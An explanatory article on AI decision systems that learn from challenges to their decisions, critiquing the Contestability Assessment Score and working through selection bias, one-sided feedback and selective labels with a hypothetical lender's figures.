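# AI systems that learn from challenges to their decisions

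## How a challenge to a decision can change the system

Banks, insurers, governments and online platforms use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, pay for a treatment or remove a post. People can often challenge decisions they think are wrong, and some challenges succeed. A successful challenge corrects one decision and gives the operator (the organisation that runs the system) information about an error that may affect others. Some operators correct only the challenged decision, while others also change the data, rules or model that produced it. Researchers call a system contestable when the people it affects can challenge its decisions. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) defines the term broadly enough to include influence on future decisions as well as the present one.

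### A refused loan

In one example, Moreira and colleagues imagine a bank with an automated credit-scoring system that approves or refuses personal loans and gives a brief reason for each result, such as a high debt-to-income ratio (debt payments as a share of income). Suppose a woman applies in March. She paid off a car loan in January, but the car lender has been slow to report it. The bank's software still counts the loan among her debts, so her ratio comes out too high and the bank refuses her.

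The bank sends her a message with the refusal and the reason. The message does not mention that she can appeal, which is stated in the bank's terms and conditions. She finds it there, fills in an online form that exists only in English, and attaches the car lender's closing statement. A separate team inside the bank handles appeals and often takes more than 30 days. The reviewer reads the statement, takes the car loan out of the sum, and grants her the money.

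Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found much the same sequence when they analysed what organisations and individuals told the Australian government about AI ethics. A person or system makes a decision. The affected person learns of it, learns that they can contest it, and gets an explanation that helps them judge whether contesting is worthwhile. They then request a review, which leads to a new decision, and they may contest that in turn until no further route remains. Lyons and colleagues also ask whether a human reviewer should examine the input data, the working of the algorithm, or the whole case afresh. The choice affects what the bank can learn from a challenge. A reviewer who checks the inputs finds the stale car loan, which gives the bank a lead to follow. If the reviewer only reconsiders the application and reaches a different view, the applicant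 gets her loan but the bank doesn't learn why the first answer was wrong.

Once a bank has recorded a challenge to its decision, with the grounds, the review and the outcome, it has a contestation event. An appeal is a contestation event that goes through a formal review procedure. An angry phone call that a clerk writes down and passes on is also a contestation event, but not an appeal. A reversal is a decision that the operator changes after a challenge. It shows that the reviewer disagreed with the first decision, but it doesn't prove that decision was wrong, because the reviewer may be mistaken or may have relied on a document that did not exist when the bank first decided.

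The appeal rate is the share of refused people who appeal, and the reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed. If a bank refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 12 win, the appeal rate is 2% and the reversal rate is 60%.

After the reversal, the bank can pay out the applicant's loan and leave the system as it was, which is reactive correction. Or it can routinely change its data, rules or model in response to challenges, which is continuous learning. The applicant never sees which it chooses. The bank that Moreira and colleagues imagine does not systematically use appeals to retrain or improve its model, so the next customer of the same slow car lender will get the same refusal. It also publishes nothing about how many appeals it gets or how they end.

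Under the formal definition of contestability from Moreira and colleagues, a challenge succeeds if it leads to either an immediate correction of the decision or an adaptation of the system, such as a model update, a data revision or an audit. A bank could therefore spend ten years correcting every wrongly refused loan that was appealed, without ever changing its model, and still satisfy this part of the definition. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing among the limits of contestability that individual grievances may fail to address systemic harms unless some mechanism brings those grievances together.

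### What an operator can change

"Changing the system" covers several quite different repairs. Roughly from the smallest to the largest, an operator can change:

1. The one decision. The bank grants this loan. If the applicant asks for a credit card the following week, the dead debt is still on file and she may well meet the same refusal.
2. A stored example or entry that the system looks up. At the bank this is her credit record. On a social media platform it might be an entry on a blocklist, such as the digital fingerprint of a banned picture, and deleting that one entry can spare every future copy of the picture.
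3. A threshold, the score at which a yes turns into a no. If the bank lowers the score it requires, some people whom it would have refused wrongly get their loans, and so do some who will not repay.
4. A written rule. The bank could instruct its software and its staff to disregard any debt for which the applicant produces a closing statement. Staff, lawyers and customers can read a rule and object to it before it takes effect, which is harder with the two items that follow.
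5. The training data, meaning the past cases from which developers build a model. The bank can correct this applicant's entry or add more cases like hers. No decision changes until someone trains the model again.
6. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that turn an application into a score. New weights can alter the outcome for people who never complained and whose files no reviewer has opened.
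7. The policy. The bank might stop using the debt-to-income ratio, or stop letting software refuse anyone without a human check. In government, the power to make a change of this size may lie with a legislature, well away from the office that runs the software.

The order is only approximate. Moving a threshold by a few points can change more decisions than retraining a model on a few hundred corrected cases. A larger repair is also not always better, as the car loan shows. The bank's model may give debt the right weight, but the debt ratio it used for this applicant was wrong. If the developers add her to the training data as someone who deserved a loan, but leave the false ratio in her entry, they nudge the model towards lending to people who really are deep in debt. A smaller repair fits better, such as correcting the credit record and the rule about closing statements, or telephoning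 the car lender.

Applicants can seldom challenge the higher items on the list themselves. Moreira and colleagues want people to be able to challenge intermediate data, causal assumptions and model parameters as well as final outcomes. Many of the Australian submissions likewise called for the permitted grounds to include the algorithm's design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. Several conceded that an individual would struggle to use such grounds, because the systems are complex and opaque and because bias is hard to see in a single case. The woman with the car loan has no way of knowing that four hundred other people had the same trouble, but the bank could know if it keeps its contestation events together and somebody reads them.

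### What "continuous" means

Continuous learning usually means retraining a model on a schedule, with people approving each new version, rather than a model rewriting itself after every appeal. Moreira and colleagues describe the most adaptive kind of system as one that lets developers regularly retrain it or update its data in response to feedback. They score systems on this, and they class learning from contestation data as an organisational requirement, alongside clear roles and routes for escalation, rather than a technical one.

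In a typical round, the operator gathers the contestation events of a month or a quarter. Staff remove duplicates and check that the recorded outcomes make sense. Developers then work out which of the seven repairs the cases call for. If retraining is needed, they train a candidate model and compare it with the current one on cases that neither was trained on, looking for groups of people whom the new version treats worse. Someone with the authority to do so then approves or refuses the release.

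Challenges change the system slowly, for sound reasons. One appeal carries little information about the thousands of other decisions that a retrained model will affect, and the reviewer who decided it may have been wrong. Frequent changes also make record-keeping harder. If an applicant contests a March decision in June, the bank needs to be able to identify which version of the model refused her, and a model that changed with every appeal would have gone through hundreds of versions in between.

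*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) diagrams a process by which challenges to a public authority's decisions can change the system. In the diagram, policy shapes software and software shapes decisions. Citizens can push back at each point by appealing a decision, taking part in the system's development, or taking part in policy-making. Two further loops carry the accumulated appeals back to developers and policy-makers. The authority collects contestations in an archive, which an automated process searches for patterns. When certain conditions hold, an alert goes to a human reviewer, who decides how to respond, and a report goes to policy-making and system development.

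The diagram is a proposal, which Alfrink and colleagues tried out with 18 professional designers in five workshops in the Netherlands. The designers' task was to make an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals more contestable. They had between 33 and 55 minutes to sketch and produced ten concepts. This is some evidence that practitioners can work with the idea, but the workshops did not test whether a city that built the loops would make fewer mistakes.

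Some systems adjust themselves without anyone approving each change. The news recommender that Moreira and colleagues use as their low-risk example updates its suggestions based on readers' likes and dislikes. But a reader who clicks "not interested" gives no reason and gets no review, and a poor suggestion wastes only a few seconds of her time. A wrong decision about a loan or benefits can do more harm.

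### Where the idea came from

*Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017) proposed contestability as a new design principle for machine-learning systems that evaluate human behaviour. It described a tool that automatically assesses psychotherapists and helps to train them, so the therapists are both its users and the people it evaluates. According to Lyons and colleagues, Hirsch's team worried that someone might use the tool's output to judge staff crudely. The team's remedies included accuracy testing, explanations with confidence scores, training for users, and continued monitoring, which goes beyond correcting single verdicts because it is meant to reveal systemic faults.

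A second line of work started from European data protection law. Article 22(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) pointed out that it was unclear which decisions the right to intervention covered, and that people might lack the information they needed to use it. He argued for "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life. At a minimum, people should be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021), which an ordinary appeals desk could provide. His larger hope was that a representative sample of the people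 concerned would take part in designing the system, so that fewer of them would need to contest its decisions later. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019) made a related case for professionals who work with decision-support software. They argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability, and called for forms of governance that keep a system's processes and outputs under continuing criticism.

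In 2022 Alfrink and three co-authors gathered this scattered literature into a design framework, which their later diagram builds on. The framework lists quality assurance after deployment among the practices that make a system contestable, and as part of that practice it treats corrections and appeals as feedback on the whole decision process. It also mentions a more direct link, in which challenges would feed into the reward signal of a model that learns by trial and error.

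Outside this circle of researchers, most people seem to have thought of contestation as something that happens after a decision, like an appeal. When the Australian government consulted on its AI ethics framework in the spring of 2019, it proposed contestability as a principle in its own right: a person affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. Of the 116 publicly available submissions, 65 discussed contestability. Lyons and colleagues read these and found that a majority treated contestation as an appeal rather than as something to design into the system. Among the exceptions was a group at Monash University, which called contestability crucial because failing AI systems can otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. This is close to the case for learning from challenges. The sample leans towards universities and companies and does not represent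 the public, but it includes many organisations that are likely to run their own contestation procedures. Those that think of contestation as an appeal will probably design their procedures that way.

An operator that also wants to learn from the challenges it receives faces three difficulties. First, many people never challenge a decision. In a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, 245 chose not to appeal, and some of them, according to *Designing for Contestation*, did not know how or expected no reply. Second, reviewers make mistakes, and the Australian submissions list fatigue, complacency and bias among the reasons. Third, some challengers lie, so a record of successful challenges can contain false lessons planted deliberately.

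## A scale that scores whether systems learn from challenges

Moreira and colleagues also proposed the Contestability Assessment Score, which rates a whole system from 0 to 1, where 0 means that nobody can challenge it. The score combines eight properties, including adaptivity, which concerns whether the system changes in response to challenges. Operators can score their own systems with a questionnaire.

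### From 92 papers to eight properties

The scale is based on a literature review. Moreira and colleagues searched research databases for papers on contestability in AI, found 94 records, and kept 60 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They added 32 papers from a preprint server and manual searches, for a total of 92. A language model extracted each paper's material on definitions, properties and evaluation methods, and the researchers worked from those extracts.

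They arrived at 21 criteria for a contestable system, two of which bear directly on learning. One is learning from contestation data. The other is barrier monitoring, which means that institutions should regularly test for usability, legal or linguistic obstacles to challenging decisions, and deal with them. The review is good evidence that researchers consider these criteria important, but it doesn't show that systems that meet them make fewer mistakes.

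The score itself uses eight broader properties. An assessor gives each one a raw score, divides that by the highest score possible, multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the eight products:

CAS = Σ (weight × score ÷ maximum score)

The weights sum to 1. Moreira and colleagues ranked the properties by priority, partly because some depend on others, and then chose one set of weights consistent with that ranking. Explainability has the largest weight, 0.30. Adaptivity has a weight of 0.10 and is scored 0 for a static system, 1 for reactive adjustments or 2 for "proactive continuous learning". Moving from reactive adjustments to continuous learning adds 0.10 × ½, or 0.05, to a system's total score.

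Other weights would be allowed, but they could not raise that figure by much. The ranking places four properties above adaptivity and one level with it. These six weights, including adaptivity's, can add up to at most 1, and none of the others is smaller than adaptivity's, so adaptivity must weigh less than one sixth. The step from reactive to continuous can therefore never add more than about 0.083.

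### A hospital's score, row by row

Moreira and colleagues' most detailed example is a deep-learning system that helps hospital radiologists read chest X-rays. It reports disease or no disease, with a heat map of the regions that influenced the result. The table shows the system's current score, its score after the changes they call highly feasible, and its score after the moderately feasible ones are added.

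| Property | Weight | Raw score now | Now | Highly feasible changes | Moderately feasible changes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
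| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.042 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.927 |

Explainability gets half marks because software produces the heat map after the decision, for a model that nobody can read directly. Openness also gets half because only clinicians, not patients, can challenge a result. Traceability gets six out of ten because only the hospital's IT staff can see the logs. Safeguards get the one available point, although Moreira and colleagues call them minimal. Adaptivity gets 1 for reactive updates, and auditing gets 1 because the hospital audits itself. Ease of contestation is low because patients have no way to challenge a result. For the last row, users rate ten statements about the explanations from 1 to 5.

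The highly feasible changes include feeding challenges back into the model, creating a formal appeal process, and telling patients about their rights. They raise adaptivity from 1 to 2, which adds 0.050, and ease of contestation from 2 to 5, which adds 0.021.

The much larger increase to 0.927 is harder to justify. Its biggest component is the extra 0.150 for explainability, which requires a model that is explainable by design. Yet none of the recommendations is to replace the hospital's model, and more accessible heat maps would still score 1. The contribution from openness also doubles to 0.120, although its raw score in the published table stays at 1. Without those two gains, the total would be 0.717.

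### Two meanings of "reactive"

Moreira and colleagues define adaptivity in the main text as whether the system updates in response to contestation events, so a score of 1 should mean that the operator adjusts the system after a complaint. But in the questionnaire, a score of 1 means reactive correction, where the operator can correct the decision with "one-off fixes without systemic change".

The examples don't make clear which meaning applies. Neither the hospital nor the bank with automated loan decisions systematically uses challenges to improve its model. Moreira and colleagues describe the two in almost the same words, but give the hospital 1 for adaptivity and the bank 0. Under the questionnaire, the bank should also get 1, because applicants can appeal and have a refusal reversed.

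This matters more because the bank's printed totals are wrong. In the June 2025 version, the table lists the bank at 0.44 now, 0.62 after the highly feasible changes and 0.85 after all of them, but its rows add up to 0.513, 0.801 and 0.96. The totals for a third example, the news recommender, are also wrong. They are printed as 0.32, 0.44 and 0.60, but the rows add up to 0.376, 0.54 and 0.872. These errors don't affect the formula, but they do affect comparisons between systems. With the sums corrected, the bank trails the hospital by 0.038 instead of 0.111. With the extra point for adaptivity as well, the bank would score 0.563, ahead of the hospital's 0.551.

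Similarly, the main text defines safeguards as protection from retaliation or harm for people who challenge a decision, but the questionnaire asks about mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions. The bank scores the full 0.12 for safeguards even though it gives no guarantee against retaliation, and 0.12 is more than any system can score for learning.

The top score for adaptivity, a 2, requires only that developers can regularly retrain the system or update its data. Moreira and colleagues add that this should reduce errors and challenges over time, but the questionnaire requires no figures for either. An operator could give itself a 2 even if it retrained its model every quarter on appeals that had been poorly reviewed and made the model worse.

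### Fewer challenges, or fewer people who try

Even if the questionnaire asked for figures, the number of challenges would be a poor measure of learning. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people in each of two quarters, and appeals fall from 20 to 10. The bank may have fixed the fault that led to half of the appeals. It may instead have moved the appeal form to a page that few people find, or applicants may have heard that appeals take months. A bank that translates its form and tells every refused applicant about it scores higher on ease of contestation, but will probably also receive more appeals.

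Barrier monitoring would help tell these cases apart, but none of the eight scored properties measures it. Ease of contestation comes closest, with ten yes-or-no items worth 0.007 each, such as whether a challenge is free, whether the process has clear timelines, and whether it is available in several languages. These items cover well-known barriers, so an operator could satisfy all ten without asking why most of the people it refuses do not appeal.

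Before introducing the scale, Moreira and colleagues give a formal definition of contestability that includes the success rate of the least successful stakeholder. The scale omits this rate. Including it would expose some unequal treatment, but if the rate is a share of the challenges people make, it is undefined for a group that never makes any.

More recent work suggests what a scored item on barriers might cover. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the structural failures that block a challenge, including opaque decisions, evidence that the affected person cannot get, appeals without clear criteria for success, and successful challenges that produce no correction, as when a bureau admits an error but does not update its record. The classification is analytical, so it does not establish which failure is most common. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that many people lack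 legal, technical and organisational resources, and recommends standard complaint templates and collective challenges so that they can pool what they have.

### How much an explanation helps

Moreira and colleagues give explainability three times the weight of adaptivity because they think people who do not understand a decision can only challenge it arbitrarily. That is plausible, but a clear explanation can still give people nothing they can use in an appeal.

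*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) covers only whether people can get a decision reversed, a narrower aim than that of Moreira and colleagues. It examines standard methods for explaining opaque models, including the one the imagined bank uses, LIME, which estimates how each input affected a particular result. LIME might indicate that an applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems backwards and suggests that the model is wrong about some people with figures close to hers, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her.

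Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should reverse a decision on other kinds of evidence: a false input whose correction changes the result, a neglected fact about the person that would overturn the decision, or disagreement about the person among equally well-supported models. The woman with the paid-off car loan had evidence of a false input. She learned roughly where to look from the bank's explanation, but she won her challenge with the lender's closing statement.

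Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, have similar doubts about explanations that describe what would have changed the result, such as having an income $5,000 higher. They consider such explanations an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

Both papers mainly concern explanations of opaque models, which get only half marks on the scale. A model simple enough to read might show an applicant the debt figure that is wrong, so there is still a case for rewarding such models. Half marks for explaining opaque models are harder to defend. The hospital gets 0.150 for its heat maps, three times what it would gain by starting to learn from challenges.

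### A dashboard that scored 0.970

In *ConGaIT*, Nguyen and Do (2025) applied the scale to their own system, a dashboard where a model estimates the stage of a patient's Parkinson's disease from how they walk and clinicians can dispute the estimate. They gave it a score of 0.970. For the ratings that call for human judgement, they used three clinicians simulated by GPT-4, although the questionnaire requires experiments with users to measure explanation quality.

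Several of the other marks are generous too. Nguyen and Do gave the dashboard 2 for explainability, but it explains an opaque neural network after the fact, which should earn 1. They gave it full marks for openness, though only clinicians can use it, and for auditing, though they describe no outside auditor. They also gave it 2 for adaptivity. The dashboard logs every dispute so that developers could use the record to refine the model, but the paper reports no retraining. Changing these four marks to 1 lowers the total to 0.660.

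*Motion2Meaning* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, measured results instead of features by counting how many of the model's errors a challenge corrected. In a simulated clinical workflow, language models reviewed 30 cases, of which the original model had got 24 right and six wrong. Llama 4 Scout corrected two of the six errors and overturned one correct result, for a net gain of one case. GPT-4o overturned none of the correct results. The sample is tiny, but these numbers could have come out badly, unlike the 0.970. They still concern only single decisions, because the model that made the errors did not change.

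For learning, the equivalent test is whether a challenge to one decision improves others. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) defines a method as "globally contestable" if a challenge to its reasoning in one case can produce an updated version that does better on different cases of the same kind, by a measure chosen in advance. If the bank changed its rule on closing statements after the car-loan appeal, it could check whether the new rule gave better answers for applicants who had never appealed. This check takes more work than choosing a number from 0 to 2, and the bank would need to know the right answers for those applicants.

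### The case for a rough scale

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scale relies on subjective assessments and may not suit every domain. They suggest automating some of the scoring and involving more people in setting the weights. They also say their framework does not fully cover systems that make extremely fast predictions. For those systems, they propose audits after the event.

In *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui (2025) criticise more broadly research that concentrates on the features of systems. They want more attention to why people contest decisions and whether an organisation's culture and legal setting encourage criticism. A retraining pipeline is one such feature, and an operator can have one even if none of its staff read the appeals.

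Still, a rough scale has practical uses. An operator with an appeals desk can truthfully claim that people may challenge its decisions, but the adaptivity row also requires it to say what happens to the system afterwards. An assessor who interprets each property consistently can track a system from year to year. Moreira and colleagues also allow others to add properties, so barrier monitoring could be added as a ninth.

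The individual rows are more informative than the total because a high score for one property can offset a low score for another. A system with 0 for adaptivity and full marks for everything else would still score 0.90. A regulator who wants to know whether an operator learns from challenges should ask for the separate adaptivity score and for evidence of what the operator changed and whether later decisions improved.

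## A lending model retrained on its successful appeals

A lender that retrains its model on successful appeals can draw the wrong lessons even when every reversal is right, because the people who appeal and win are not a random sample of those it wrongly refused. A hypothetical lender with made-up figures shows how large the error can be.

### Equal errors, unequal appeals

Suppose the lender's model has refused 5,000 people in group A and 5,000 in group B, and that many people in B cannot read the language of the appeal form. In each group, 1,000 of those refused would have repaid a loan, so they were wrongly refused, and the other 4,000 would have defaulted. Of the wrongly refused, 40% appeal in A and 5% in B, and reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed refusals in each group. Assume for now that nobody appeals a correct refusal.

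| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongful refusals (hidden from the lender) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 400 | 50 |
| Reversals | 320 | 40 |
| Reversals per 100 refusals | 6.4 | 0.8 |

If the lender counts reversals as its errors, it will infer that the model errs eight times as often in group A, although 20% of refusals are wrongful in both groups. This is selection bias, which occurs when the cases a system learns from differ systematically from the cases it decides. The reversal rate is 80% in both groups, so it would not reveal the bias.

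Suppose the developers make the model more generous to applicants like those in A until A produces no more reversals than B. Wrongful refusals in A will have fallen from 1,000 to 125, which leads to 125 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 40 reversals, the same number as in B. Group B still has 1,000 wrongful refusals, so the lender has created an eightfold gap between two groups that started with the same number.

The size of the gap in appeals is made up, but its causes are familiar. Lyons and colleagues note that cost, lack of time and not knowing one's legal rights can stop people from appealing government decisions in court. Each of these obstacles affects some people more than others.

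### The chance that a refusal ends in a reversal

For a refused applicant with recorded characteristics x, the general formula is:

P(reversal | x) = w·c·s + (1 − w)·c′·f

Here w is the chance that the refusal was wrong, and c and c′ are the appeal rates after wrongful and rightful refusals. A review reverses a wrongful refusal with probability s and a rightful one with probability f. All five can vary with x. The first product covers wrongly refused people who appeal and win, and the second covers rightly refused people who appeal and win.

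In group A, where c′ is zero for now, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064, and in group B it gives 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.008. The lender can observe these two results, but it wants to know w.

Researchers face a similar problem when they train models on a few confirmed positive cases and many unconfirmed ones. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* uses the term "propensity score" for the chance that a true positive gets its label. In its example, whether a sick person sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. For the lender, the propensity score is c·s, the chance that a wrongful refusal is reversed.

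### Weighting the rare reversals more heavily

If the lender knows c and s, it can count each reversal as 1/(c·s) wrongful refusals. In group A the weight is 1/0.32, or 3.125, so 320 reversals represent 320 × 3.125 = 1,000 wrongful refusals. In group B the weight is 1/0.04, or 25, so 40 reversals represent 40 × 25 = 1,000. Both estimates are now correct. The developers can use the same weights in training, so that one reversal from B influences the model as much as eight from A.

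This is inverse probability weighting, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s. In *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) proved that, with a general form of the correction, a model can learn at about the same rate as it would from unbiased data if one knows how the selection distorted each sample and the samples together cover the whole population. They also warn that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the selection worked.

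A lender seldom has that understanding. If nobody in some part of group B appeals, c is zero there, and the lender has no reversals to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such gaps are common when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. They propose accepting the experts' judgement in cases where experts almost always agree. That makes sense when the law makes a defendant ineligible for bail. For loans, it would mean assuming that anyone every officer refuses deserves to be refused, which is unsafe if the officers share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the possibility of shared prejudice to later work.

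More often, c is above zero but unknown. If the lender believes that 10% of wrongly refused people in B appeal, when only 5% do, it will estimate 500 wrongful refusals instead of 1,000. If it believes 2.5%, it will estimate 2,000. It cannot calculate c from its own appeals, because it would first need to know how many people it had wrongly refused.

Weighting can also mislead when the average c is correct but c varies with something the lender does not record. Suppose half of the 1,000 wrongly refused people in B have a relative who helps with forms. They appeal at 9% and the other half at 1%, so the average is still 5%. Reviewers reverse 36 refusals in the first half and 4 in the second. With a weight of 25, these stand for 900 and 100 people, although each half has 500. The total of 1,000 is right, but the retrained model learns mainly about people with helpful relatives, whose finances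 may be quite different from those of the other half.

### When the reviewers are wrong

Some people also appeal refusals that were correct. Suppose 2,000 of the 8,000 rightly refused applicants do so, and reviewers mistakenly grant 10% of them a loan. That adds 200 mistaken reversals to the 360 correct ones, so more than a third of the 560 reversals in the training data are wrong, even though reviewers were right about 90% of these applicants. The share is so high because only 450 wrongly refused applicants appealed, compared with 2,000 rightly refused ones.

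Inverse weighting magnifies the effect of mistaken reversals. If 1,800 of the 2,000 extra appeals come from A and 200 from B, reversals rise to 500 in A and 60 in B. Under the old weights, the estimates of wrongful refusals become about 1,560 in A and 1,500 in B. B's estimate counts 20 mistaken reversals as 500 wrongly refused people.

The lender can correct for this by solving the formula for w. If r is the number of reversals divided by the number of refusals, then:

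w = (r − c′·f) / (c·s − c′·f)

For group B, r is 0.012, c′ is 200/4,000, or 0.05, and f is 0.1, so the result is 0.007/0.035, which is the true 20%. But the lender now needs four rates that it may not know. If c·s equals c′·f, a wrongful refusal is no more likely to be reversed than a rightful one, and the lender can't estimate w from reversals.

Because a reversal leads to a loan, the lender can eventually see from its loan records that 200 of its 560 reinstated borrowers defaulted, and remove those cases from the training data. It still can't identify the 90 wrongly refused people who appealed and lost, or the 1,550 who never appealed, so even the corrected count of reversals gives only a minimum for the number of wrongful refusals.

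### Borrowers who have no reason to appeal

Appeals are one-sided feedback. They reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because a borrower who should have been refused takes the loan and doesn't appeal. If the lender updates its model only on reversals, it can therefore only loosen the rule. For example, it might lower the required score by five points after every quarter with more than 100 reversals, and no appeal would show that it had lowered the score too far.

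Defaults would show it, so the lender also needs its repayment records. These are one-sided in the opposite direction, because people who were refused have no loan to repay. *Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) named this second kind of feedback, and computer scientists have studied it since. In the paper's example, a learner inspects apples one by one and either tastes each one, which corresponds to approving a loan, or discards it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it.

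Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Take a learner that sees the truth about every apple, and suppose it tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and discards at most M₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner that sees only what it tastes and makes, over T apples, an expected number of mistakes of at most:

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

One-sided feedback makes learning much slower but does not prevent it. If M₊ and M₋ are both 4, the limit is 404 mistakes in 10,000 apples, compared with 8 under full feedback. In a million apples the limit is 4,004, so it falls from about 4% of apples to 0.4%.

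The result assumes that some rule available to the learner classifies every apple correctly. No such rule exists for loans, since two people with identical files can fare differently. Raman and colleagues proved that, in this case, the learner's extra mistakes compared with the best available rule need grow no faster than roughly the square root of T, as long as the set of possible rules is not too complex.

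The converted learner relies on chance to decide when to taste. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that when a perfect rule exists, a deterministic learner can master any set of rules that a randomised one can. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses the order in which it examines cases, which a lender with a queue of applicants mostly can't do. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* offers two more practical methods for cases with recorded characteristics, one of which measures the model's uncertainty to decide when accepting a case is worth the risk.

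All of these learners get accurate feedback on the cases they accept. Applicants who polish their files to win approval make learning harder, and *Strategic Apple Tasting* (2023) points out that this behaviour and one-sided feedback can make each other worse.

### Judging a model on people it never tested

Bail courts have the same difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term selective labels for outcomes that are visible only because of an earlier human decision. Its method for comparing a model with human judges, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, then removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The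 outcomes of the remaining defendants are known, so researchers can compare the model's failures with the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the judges see similar defendants, as they do when courts assign cases more or less at random.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use such data to train models, not only to evaluate them. For example, two loan officers might each get 1,000 randomly assigned applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 540 repay. The lenient officer approves 700, of whom 610 repay. The 100 extra approvals brought 70 extra repayments. If the officers' difference in leniency is unrelated to the applicants' hidden chances of repaying, the lender can conclude that 70% of all the applicants would repay.

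Chen and colleagues consider that condition too strong for most purposes. Their view is plausible, since a lenient officer's extra approvals tend to be the doubtful cases. Without the condition, the lender can only put limits on the repayment rate. Of the lenient officer's applicants, 610 have repaid and 90 have defaulted, so the true repayment rate lies somewhere between 61% and 91%. Chen and colleagues therefore also provide a way to train a model that performs as well as possible across the whole range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives ranges when the decision-makers may have seen facts that the data omit. It gives exact answers only when the recorded facts explain the selection and every kind of case has some chance of a visible outcome.

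Randomised trials can narrow the uncertainty further. D'Amour (2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, using his own experience with a microlender. In their design, some officers see a model's advice and others don't. One can then calculate exactly how much the advice changes the officers' error rate, provided an applicant's outcome depends only on the decision about her and not on who made it. For a model that would decide alone, the calculation again gives only a range, which stays wide because the applicants whom the officers refused and the model would have approved could all have repaid or all have defaulted.

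An automated lender could assign applicants at random to a strict or a lenient approval threshold, which would create the same variation that human lenders get from having strict and lenient loan officers.

The invented lender also needs to choose its training labels carefully. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, proved that prejudice in past decisions can lead a model to favour the group that was discriminated against. If officers who dislike a group lend only to members who seem exceptionally reliable, for reasons not recorded in the file, those borrowers will repay unusually well, and a model trained on their repayments will favour the group. The result holds only if the officers act on a plain dislike of the group and see facts the model does not. It fails if developers train the model to imitate the officers, or if they count everyone the officers turned away as a bad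 case. The lender would make a similar mistake if it labelled every refusal that wasn't reversed as correct, which would mislabel 680 people in group A and 960 in group B.

### Models that shape their next training data

Retraining adds a complication because the model in use affects the data for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. It calls predictions "performative" when they influence what they predict.

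They proved that repeated retraining settles under three conditions. The measure of error must change smoothly with the data, it must curve upwards strongly enough to have one clear minimum, and a small change in the model must cause only a limited change in the population. If any of these fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives these three conditions for this guarantee.

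A model that has settled is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might do better on its own data. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. If μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence, retraining settles on a coefficient of μ/(1 − ε), while the coefficient with the least error is μ/(1 − 2ε). With both μ and ε at 0.2, retraining settles on 0.25, but the best value is about 0.33.

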